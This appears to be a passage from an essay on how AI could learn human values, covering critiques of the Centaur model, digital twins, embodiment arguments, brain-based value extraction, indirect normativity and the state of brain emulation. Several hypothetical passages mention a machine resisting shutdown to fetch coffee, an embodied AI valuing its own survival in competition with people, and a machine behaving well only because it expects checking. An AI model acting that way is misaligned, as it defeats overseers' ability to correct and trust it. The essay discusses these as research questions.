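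Other critics doubt that Centaur behaves much like a person. It sees all of a participant's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, and *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can make a model seem more humanlike than it is. Suppose someone chooses option A 50 times, notices that B now pays better, and chooses B 50 times. A rule that always predicts she will repeat her previous choice will be right 98 times out of 99. But if the rule plays the game itself, starting with A, it will keep choosing A even after B starts to pay better.

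Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play such a game by itself. One option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that now paid out less often. Llama predicted choices less accurately but came closer to switching as it should. The researchers compared the models with a simulated learner in this game, so the result is weaker evidence about people. But they also used human data from a test in which people sort cards by an unstated rule and must notice when the rule changes. Centaur had not trained on this test. It made many more errors than people did, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

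Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play a different game by itself, and found that it won and explored its options about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues tried the same game and found that Centaur didn't adjust to the number of turns left, whereas people explore more when they have time to use what they learn. A model can apparently match people's average behaviour without responding to the same things they do.

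In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur follows an experiment's instructions. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur largely did not follow it, and still predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialised models did in all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of past choices, Centaur still outperformed those models in two of the tasks. They conclude that it relies on statistical patterns and does not truly understand the tasks.

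That conclusion goes a little too far. In the test with the letter J, the text still described each round and the points the participant had won, so an attentive reader could have worked out the task. The participants never received the order to choose J, so a model had to ignore it to predict their choices. Centaur also did better with the original instructions than without them. But the result still matters for values, because a single new fact often changes what people do. If the instructions said that pressing J would now give a stranger an electric shock, most participants would stop pressing it, but a model that relied on their earlier choices would predict that they would continue.

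### Copies of particular people

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to imitate individual people with a language model. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the researchers gave each transcript to a model that then answered questions as that person. On a long-running survey of social attitudes, the models matched the person's answers about 69% of the time. People matched their own answers only 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported a score of 85%. The interviews improved the score, but models given only basic facts such as a person's age, race and politics still scored 71% on the same scale.

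Allowing for people's inconsistency is reasonable, but dividing a copy's score by how often people repeat their own answers makes the copies look somewhat better than they are. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a person gives the one that reflects her settled view 90% of the time. Her answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A copy that always gave her settled view would match her 90% of the time, which is more often than she matches herself. A copy that matched her 69% of the time would score 84% by the researchers' method (0.69 ÷ 0.82), but only 77% of what a perfect copy could achieve (0.69 ÷ 0.9).

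Later research on *digital twins*, models that use detailed information about a person to answer questions as that person would, found weaker results. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) measured how well differences between people's answers matched differences between their twins' answers. The average correlation was about 0.2, roughly as strong as the link between height and intelligence. It was 0.145 for models given a less detailed description of the person and 0.08 for models given no description.

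Another twin study had reported a much higher correlation, but it compared each person's answers across questions. The choice of method makes a large difference. Suppose three people rate how wrong some acts are from 1 to 9, and a model gives the same answers for all of them:

| | Stealing from a friend | Taking the last slice | Arriving late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Dev | 8 | 2 | 3 |
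| Eli | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Model, for everyone | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The model's answers correlate with each person's at more than 0.9 across the three questions, but it has learned nothing specific to any one person. Its answers don't reflect that Eli minds about the last slice far more than Dev does, a difference that would matter to anyone who wanted a machine to act for Eli.

People's inconsistency can't explain a correlation as low as 0.2. If people's answers to the twins' questions were only as consistent as those in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, where repeated answers correlated at 0.66, a twin that captured everyone's lasting views could still reach about 0.81, the square root of 0.66. The twins improved with more personal information, so a better method or a longer interview may close some of the gap. For now, models seem to predict what people have in common much better than what distinguishes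 one person from another.

### When the questions change

Even a twin that predicted someone almost perfectly might have learned the wrong rule. Suppose a woman answers 1,000 questions about promises. She thinks people should keep their promises unless doing so would seriously hurt someone, but only ten of the questions involve serious harm. A twin that has learned "always keep promises" will get 99% of them right. If she then goes into hospital and leaves the twin to run her affairs, and keeping half of the promises it handles would seriously hurt someone, it will be wrong half the time.

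More questions of the same kind would hardly help, because the two rules almost always give the same answer to them. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding makes a similar point about Centaur. If the training and test questions allow the same shortcuts, a test can't reveal that a model is using them. Researchers could look for unusual questions on which the likely rules disagree, but they would have to think of those rules first.

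The danger grows when a machine acts on its predictions, because it looks for whatever has the highest predicted value. Imagine that a twin is choosing a holiday for the woman from 1,000 familiar kinds, all worth 5 to her. If its estimates are typically off by 1 point in either direction, the highest will be about 8.2. That is a harmless mistake, since the holiday it picks is as good as any other. Now add 100 holidays unlike anything she has tried, which are worth only 2 to her. The twin knows less about these, so its estimates are typically off by 3. The highest of them will be about 9.5, and the twin will usually send her on one of the holidays she would like least. (These figures assume that the errors follow a normal distribution.)

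The twin in this example fails because it searches for high estimates, which are most likely to be errors where it has the least information. It doesn't have to be careless or hostile to fail this way. Its estimates are right on average for both kinds of holiday, and it would do well in a test on holidays picked at random. A human friend might make the same mistake, but a friend usually considers a handful of options and asks before booking something strange.

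### Would a machine need a body to share human values?

Some philosophers think a machine would go wrong in new situations unless it lived in the world as people do. In *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, Cruz (2019) grants Bostrom's claim that high intelligence could in principle go with any goal, but thinks the claim leaves out constraints that real agents face. He argues that a machine would need a body closely coupled to its surroundings to cope with an open-ended world. It would then share a world with limited resources, need to cooperate with others, and depend on tools and a culture that others had built. Cruz thinks human morality grows out of these conditions, so he expects machines' values to differ from people's no more than people's values differ from one another. He thinks a simulated body would be enough if the machine perceived and thought as if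 it had a real one.

An agent living under these conditions has to deal with others, but not necessarily well. Cruz lists deception and open conflict among the ways to settle a clash over resources. People also cooperate partly because nobody is strong enough to manage alone, but a very capable machine might be. And human values vary enough to include those of tyrants. Cruz replies that a machine with alien goals would not seem intelligent to us in the full sense, whereas even a dog does. He may be right about how people would use the word, but such a machine could do a great deal of harm whether or not they called it intelligent.

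Xu and colleagues' results also bear on Cruz's argument, because models without a body have already learned much of what people consider good and bad. A body therefore isn't necessary for *knowing* about shared morality. Cruz could fairly answer that his claim is about what governs a machine's conduct, but then his prediction has no evidence until someone builds the kind of machine he describes.

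Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) make a more modest case in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*. They point out that children first learn how the world works by acting in it and later attach language to that knowledge, while developers of robots often start with a language model and attach vision and movement to it. Someone who says "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile" relies on the listener to know how to grip a cup and how people feel when one breaks. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest training future systems partly through social interaction, so that their picture of the world is shared with people and fits human norms. If they are right, systems trained this way should come closer to people in how they mention feelings in Chlapanis and colleagues' experiments, which would be a useful test because making the models larger didn't help.

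The enactive argument in Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* goes further. Cannon starts from the worry that a machine might solve climate change by getting rid of people, which would solve the problem as stated but miss what made it a problem for us. Cannon argues that a being's values depend on what is relevant to it, which in turn depends on what kind of being it is. Cannon concludes that similar kinds of beings will have similar values, so designers should make AI as much like humans as possible. It should have a body, live among people, use tools as extensions of itself, and have to keep itself going as a living thing does.

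Chlapanis and colleagues' results are the best evidence for this view among the experiments described here. When asked, their models could recognise that a word was related to emotion, but they brought emotion up much less than people did. We would expect roughly this from a system that has information about human concerns but for which those concerns are not relevant.

Cannon's premises don't imply that a machine *must* resemble us to share our values. The square of a number depends on the number, but 3 and −3 have the same square. Similarly, values could depend on what kind of being someone is, and two very different kinds of being could still arrive at the same values. Danziger and colleagues' participants couldn't feel pain but had learned that it is bad for others. However, they were like other people in nearly every other respect, so this finding goes only a small way towards showing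 that a machine could do the same.

Being alike doesn't guarantee agreement either. Cannon accepts this, noting that humans are very similar to one another and have still built nuclear weapons. The proposal might even create a new conflict. Cannon sets out to address, among other concerns, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's fear that a machine told to fetch coffee would resist being switched off, because it could no longer fetch the coffee. A machine built on the enactive model would want to survive for its own sake, even without a task to complete. Humans value their own survival too, but sharing that value could put the machine in competition with them.

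Prediction tests can't show whether a machine is moved by what people value, because a con man who can predict people's values without sharing them would pass too. We would learn more by watching what the machine does when honesty puts it at a disadvantage and nobody seems to be checking, which is how people learn about one another. Even then, the machine might behave well because it has learned that someone usually is checking.

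Researchers can at least look inside a machine. In two small models from Google, Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features whose activity rose and fell with people's ratings of how social or emotional a word was. Holding one of the social features at a high level raised the share of social answers in the model's lists by 14.7 percentage points. This changed what the model brought up unprompted, but they didn't test whether it would also change how the model treated anyone.

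## What could be extracted from a model of a brain?

A model of a person's brain would give researchers more to study than her words and choices do. An accurate enough model would show how she would act in situations she never faces, and what would be going on in her head as she acted. Researchers could search it for the parts that hold her values, copy those parts and discard the rest. Or they could run the whole model, talk to it as they would to her, and treat its answers as hers.

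Copying the values out of the model works only if the mechanisms behind them can be separated from the rest. Running the whole model doesn't require this, because the birthday guest's politeness would stay connected to her memories of parties, her beliefs about sugar and her habit of counting slices.

### What does a brain learn to achieve?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) examines a plan for copying values from the brain into AI systems. Developers train an artificial neural network by choosing a *loss function*, which measures how badly the network is doing, and changing the network to reduce that measure. Under the plan, they would work out which loss functions and reward functions shape the brain and give some of them to AI systems, leaving out the ones behind aggression and the pursuit of power. They could not learn which to leave out from recordings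 of a brain, so the plan relies on the developers' values as well as the brain's.

One way to infer a loss function is to train many networks on different tasks and compare their activity with recordings from a brain. If networks that learned to recognise objects match the visual cortex best, perhaps the visual cortex learned in a similar way. Researchers have made such comparisons for sight, hearing, smell, language and movement.

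The comparisons find many resemblances but rarely show which loss function is right. A public benchmark called Brain-Score rates networks by how well they match brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues plotted its scores for nine sets of visual data and found that they had hardly risen in six years, though AI systems quickly master most benchmarks. One possible reason is that very different loss functions produce similar activity. In a study they cite, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain activity of people listening to English podcasts. The listeners spoke only English, so their brains can't have learned by translating German.

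Another way is to combine inverse reinforcement learning with recordings of the brain's reward circuits, using the recordings to narrow down which reward functions could explain a person's behaviour. Mineault and colleagues warn that the brain's rewards are more complicated than those in most models. They arise inside the body, have many components, shrink as needs are met and change over a lifetime, so a reward function that fits the guest at 20 may not fit her at 60. Inverse reinforcement learning also works only for small sets of situations, under assumptions that probably don't hold. Most experiments on reward in people use simple games like the Iowa gambling task, which reveal little about what people want for its own sake.

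Researchers could also compare species to find drives that evolved long ago, such as those behind feeding and parental care. Mineault and colleagues discuss a proposal by Sarma and Hay that human values combine what people share with other mammals, what human thinking adds, and what culture adds. If that is right, comparing species would reveal the mammalian part. The guest's habit of leaving the last slice would mostly come from human thinking and culture.

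Mineault and colleagues call the plan promising, but the first obstacle they list is the difficulty of identifying a single loss function. They hope that better benchmarks, experiments that alter brain activity, and richer data will help.

### Complete data on a games console

More data might not be enough. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a device that engineers already understand completely, the processor in an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors and simulated every transistor. Jonas and Kording could therefore record everything the simulated chip did as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and could remove any part of it.

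They first removed each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games. Some of these were necessary only for Donkey Kong. They do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and a different game might need them too, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that they were specific to Donkey Kong.

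Next they looked for transistors whose activity followed something meaningful, as Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had looked for neurons that followed the value of juice. A few responded strongly to the brightness of the last dot on the screen, but none of those they examined was directly involved in setting it. They also searched the activity of all the transistors for a few underlying patterns. This correctly picked out the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory, but explained little about how the chip works.

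Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is very different from a chip, and that three games starting up are a narrow sample of what a chip can do. Their methods might work better on brains, whose regions seem to be more specialised. Ballesta and colleagues' experiment on juice choices was also more demanding than most of these tests. The study shows that a method can produce convincing results from complete data that are still wrong about what the parts are for, but it doesn't rule out finding values in a brain.

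The console also illustrates what separable values might look like. The rule that gives a player points in Donkey Kong is in the program on the game's cartridge, which anyone can pull out and plug into another console. A perfect map of the processor's wiring would not contain it. What a person learns to care about, by contrast, probably depends on the strengths of connections throughout her brain, many of which also store other things she knows, so her values are unlikely to be in a separate part that could be removed.

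### What makes a circuit a reward circuit?

Even if researchers understood what every circuit did, they would still have to decide which ones to call "reward" and which to call "bias". Mineault and colleagues suggest working backwards from the brain's *reward prediction errors*, the signals that many dopamine neurons send when things turn out better or worse than expected. In the simplest model, which ignores discounting, the error at each moment is

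error = reward + new prediction − old prediction

where each prediction is of the reward still to come. Suppose an electrode records an error of 3 when an unexpected cake comes into the guest's view and an error of 1 when she eats a slice. At least two accounts fit.

| | Reward when the cake appears | Prediction after it appears | Reward when she eats | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to eat cake | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 + 3 − 0 = 3, then 4 + 0 − 3 = 1 |
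| She mostly enjoys looking at it | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 + 0 − 0 = 3, then 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |

A researcher could try taking the cake away before she eats it. If she wanted to eat it, the error should be 0 + 0 − 3 = −3, whereas if she mostly enjoyed looking at it, the error should be 0. But a result of −3 would also fit a third account, in which seeing the cake has a reward of 3 and losing it has a reward of −3. In general, the errors stay the same if one adds any amount to the reward for entering a situation, subtracts it from the reward for leaving, and lowers the prediction in between by the same amount.

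Recording the predictions separately would settle the matter only if the researcher knew which neurons carried them. A cell that becomes active when the cake appears might be predicting pleasure or registering it. Mineault and colleagues add that the real signals vary between neurons and depend on the animal's internal state, which makes the calculation even harder.

A functionalist can reply that "reward" isn't an arbitrary label. A signal is a reward signal in the technical sense if it strengthens whatever the animal did just before it, and researchers can test this by switching the signal on. Neuroscientists can therefore discover reward circuits, but a reward in this sense needn't be something the person values. Cigarettes, for example, reward a smoker in this way even if she wants to quit.

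The word "bias" raises the same problem. Suppose researchers find a circuit in the guest's brain that makes tomorrow's discomfort count for less, and that she refuses the late slice when they silence it. They might describe this as correcting a bias or as taking away some of her spontaneity. Brain data rule out many of the combinations of planner and reward that fit her behaviour, because most of them describe machinery her brain doesn't contain. But calling this circuit a bias still requires a normative assumption.

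### Asking the whole mind

The chip that Jonas and Kording studied also gives some hope for running a brain without interpreting it. A map of the chip's wiring was enough to simulate it perfectly, even though standard methods couldn't explain how it worked. If a brain were similar, people could talk to an emulated person without knowing which of her circuits did what.

The model would have to reproduce the causes of a person's judgments as well as the judgments themselves. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a *simulation*, which matches what a system does, from an *emulation*, which also reproduces the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the language model would probably invent one. An emulation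 would either have the memory or report that it didn't. The same distinction should apply to values. The language model could produce a plausible opinion on a moral question the diarist never considered, but an emulation would have to think the question through as the diarist would.

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) uses this idea to define a goal for a powerful machine. Indirect normativity means specifying a machine's values by pointing to a process that would produce them, rather than by writing them down (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Christiano first defines an emulation of a particular person mathematically, then imagines her in a simple virtual world with an extremely powerful computer and as much time as she wants. The machine's goal is whatever utility function she would eventually write down.

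Nobody has to run the emulation. The machine can act on its best guess about what she would write, just as a friend can guess that she wouldn't want her house burned down before she has reflected on it. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* similarly defines the utility of a possible world as how good the person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. If the machine estimates an 80% chance that she would give a world 10 points and a 20% chance that she would give it none, it treats that world as worth 8.

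Christiano described this as the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI. It avoids several problems that defeat other methods. The emulated guest can read the recipe and correct her mistaken belief about walnuts, so nobody has to separate that belief from her tastes. She can also decide for herself whether the late slice was a lapse.

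But somebody has to decide when to copy her, what she can read, and whether she may edit her own mind before she starts thinking. The timing matters because she might start with different priorities late at night after several glasses of wine than on a Monday morning. Each of these choices is a normative assumption, though a much smaller one than a complete theory of her mistakes.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a related proposal in 2004, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. A machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would do this for humanity as a whole and act where the resulting wishes agreed. In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so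 the machine should give him box B.

Fred's case is easy because only one of his beliefs has to change. An emulation could also think faster on a faster computer. Becoming more like the person one wishes to be is harder, because it changes what someone is like. To extrapolate the reluctant smoker, the machine would have to remove her craving but keep her love of long conversations on the balcony, which may be partly a love of smoking there. It would have to determine which of these belongs to her real wishes. So coherent extrapolated volition avoids separating values from minds only as long as it adds to what people know, and has to separate them again once it starts improving the people themselves.

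### Would she always reach the same answer?

These proposals assume that long reflection has a definite outcome. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. He had found this the most plausible view of the subject, but came to doubt that it could give anyone an authoritative standard unless some strong empirical assumptions held. One problem he discusses is that a person could become many different idealised selves, so the answer may be indeterminate.

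Suppose Alice wants to donate her organs to save lives but has a religious objection. The order in which she thinks about things could determine whether she ends up for or against donating. Say her attitude runs from −10 (completely against) to 10 (completely in favour), and she starts at 0. She reads two equally persuasive books, one in favour and one against, and each moves her halfway from her current view to the end of the scale it argues for. If she reads the book in favour first, she moves to 5 and then to −2.5, so she ends up against donating. If she reads the other book first, she moves to −5 and then to 2.5, so she ends up in favour.

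More time wouldn't help. If Alice kept rereading the two books in turn, her attitude would end up swinging between about 3.3 and −3.3, and her answer would depend on which book she had read last.

Real people can do better than this, because they can notice that the book they read last always seems the most convincing. An emulation would make this effect easier to detect. Researchers could start many identical copies of Alice, give them the same books in different orders and compare their conclusions. They could also ask one copy to price a bet before choosing between bets and another to choose first, which nobody can do with a real person in the same state both times. If nearly all the copies agreed, that would be strong evidence that Alice's values determined the answer. If half favoured donating and half opposed it, the experiment would show that her values left the question open, and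 someone would have to decide what to do.

In Carlsmith's view, the person herself has to decide. He thinks she can't forever aim to match the self she would become, and must take an active part in creating herself, often now. This seems right for questions the copies would disagree on, and less convincing where they would all agree, since Alice would then have good reason to take their conclusion seriously. But nobody knows how many questions are of each kind.

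### A body and somewhere to live

An emulated person would need more than a brain. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, a model must turn the brain's activity into speech and movement, and supply the brain with light, sound and the effects of hormones. It must also reproduce how the brain changes as it learns. Experts still disagree about whether an emulation would have to include the whole body.

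People who lose much of the feeling in their bodies generally seem to keep their values, which suggests that a rough simulated body might be enough for a short conversation. But Christiano's proposal could involve thousands of years of thought, and no evidence from patients covers a period that long. Small errors would also accumulate. Suppose the model's learning rules preserved 99.9% of a person's values each year, apart from changes she would have made anyway. About 99% would remain after ten years, but only about 37% after a thousand. Long reflection therefore depends heavily on how brains change, which is one of the hardest things to measure.

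Her surroundings matter too. The guest learned her manners from other people, and after a century alone she might care little about manners. Giving her company would help, but the company would influence her conclusions. If a designer filled her virtual world with cheerful, agreeable characters, she might come to value agreeableness. Other emulated people would be less artificial companions, but then the experiment would involve a whole community.

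She would also have interests that the original guest lacks. An emulated person depends on electricity and on somebody's willingness to keep the computer running. If someone asked her what the future should be like, she might sincerely put more weight on the safety of computers than the original would. Christiano's definition lets her think for as long as she likes, but it doesn't ensure that she keeps thinking like the original.

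### What would we owe an emulated person?

If an emulation can think about what matters to her, she may also be able to suffer. Most functionalists would expect this, since a complete emulation reproduces everything they think a mental state consists of. People who think consciousness requires a living body would expect an emulation to give the right answers without feeling anything. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* mentions emulations as a possible "ground-truth" for human values but leaves their moral status aside.

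In 2014 the researcher Anders Sandberg proposed that, as a precaution, we assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Under that rule, shutting an emulated guest in a virtual room until she had worked out her values would need at least as much justification as doing the same to the guest herself. She might have agreed before the scan, but she couldn't have known what centuries of it would be like, so she would need some way to stop.

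The best way to check Alice's answers would make this problem worse. Running 1,000 copies of her for 100 years each, to see whether the order of her reading mattered, would mean 100,000 years of experience, and someone would have to decide what happened to the copies afterwards. Researchers could use fewer copies or shorter runs, but they would learn less about whether her values determined her answers.

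Christiano's definition may only partly avoid the problem. The machine just has to estimate what the emulated person would conclude, and a rough estimate probably harms nobody. But a very capable machine computing a precise answer might model her thoughts in so much detail that it would in effect be running the emulation. To prevent this, its builders would need to limit how closely it could model her, and so accept a less certain answer.

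### How close is brain emulation in 2026?

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a fly's. The most visible progress has been in mapping how neurons connect. A complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections is called a *connectome*. To make one, researchers slice a dead brain very thinly, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and use AI and human proofreaders to trace each neuron from slice to slice.

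| Nervous system | Complete map | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 1986 | 302 |
| Fruit fly larva | 2023 | About 3,000 |
| Adult female fruit fly (brain) | 2024 | 139,255 |
| Adult male fruit fly (brain and nerve cord) | 2026 | 166,700 |
| Mouse (brain) | None | About 70 million |
| Human (brain) | None | About 86 billion |

The figure for the female fly comes from the FlyWire project, which also counted more than 50 million connections. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the male fly's map in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* from MRC LMB, one of the laboratories involved. A human brain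 has about half a million times as many neurons as a fly's. Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved* puts the number of connections between them at about 100 trillion.

The male fly's map offers some support for looking for values in particular places. Males and females respond differently to some of the same sights and smells. Just under 5% of the neurons in the male's brain exist only in males or differ between the sexes, and they are concentrated in regions that help make decisions. So wiring can show roughly where two animals differ in what they pursue, at least when the difference is as large as this one and the genes behind it are well known. It would be much harder to find differences in what two polite guests value.

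Cost is a serious obstacle for larger brains. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for proofreading, or roughly $100 to $300 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total for a human brain to about $86 billion.

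A map of a brain's wiring isn't enough to simulate it, as work on the worm shows. In 2011 the researcher David Dalrymple wrote that he would be extremely surprised if simulating the worm's 302 neurons was still an open problem in 2020. Some models reproduce particular behaviours of the worm, but Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* (2025) reports that the problem was still open in 2025, largely because researchers lacked data on how the living neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

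Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that the wiring gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the neurons' electrical properties. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues modeled the female fly's brain without these details by giving every neuron the same properties and multiplying all the connection counts by a single number found by trial and error. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to some tastes and touches, and which pathways help control feeding and grooming.

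That is impressive for such a simple model, but what a person cares about may depend on what the model omits. When a Parkinson's patient who has always been careful with money starts taking a dopamine agonist and begins to gamble, a map of her brain's wiring might look almost the same as it did the week before. Most brain models still leave out chemicals like dopamine that alter how whole circuits behave, so they couldn't capture this change.

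In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating beside a flickering image of a brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the system worked. When the virtual fly touched sugar or dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model and ran it for 15 milliseconds. It then read the activity of a few neurons that the company had picked by hand and converted it into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". A ready-made model of the fly's body, with walking and grooming already built in, turned these commands into movement. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that work. A short script that made the body groom if dusty, eat if it found sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

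The map of the male fly includes the nerve cord, so a brain model based on it could control a virtual body more directly. People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games, but Mineault found that most of the demonstrations he could check didn't run all the way from sensation to movement through the fly's own circuits. One demonstration's creator admitted that the fly had been trained on a single piece of music and couldn't play others. Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual flies are not conscious.

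Work on human brains is much less detailed. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that researchers in a project announced in November plan to scan roughly 100 people for about 14,000 hours in total over five years, and to train an AI model on the results. Around 140 hours per person is far more than most imaging studies collect. But the scanners can't detect single neurons, so the result would be a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition.

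Researchers could still learn a good deal from a simulation like that about how people's brains respond to a moral dilemma or to food. But connecting it to a language model so that people could talk to it could mislead them. The language model can already discuss values the way people do, just as Eon's virtual body could already walk. It could give fluent and reasonable answers about honesty or friendship even if the brain model contributed almost nothing. To find out whether the answers came from the brain model, researchers could swap in a model of someone else's brain and see whether the answers changed to match that person's.
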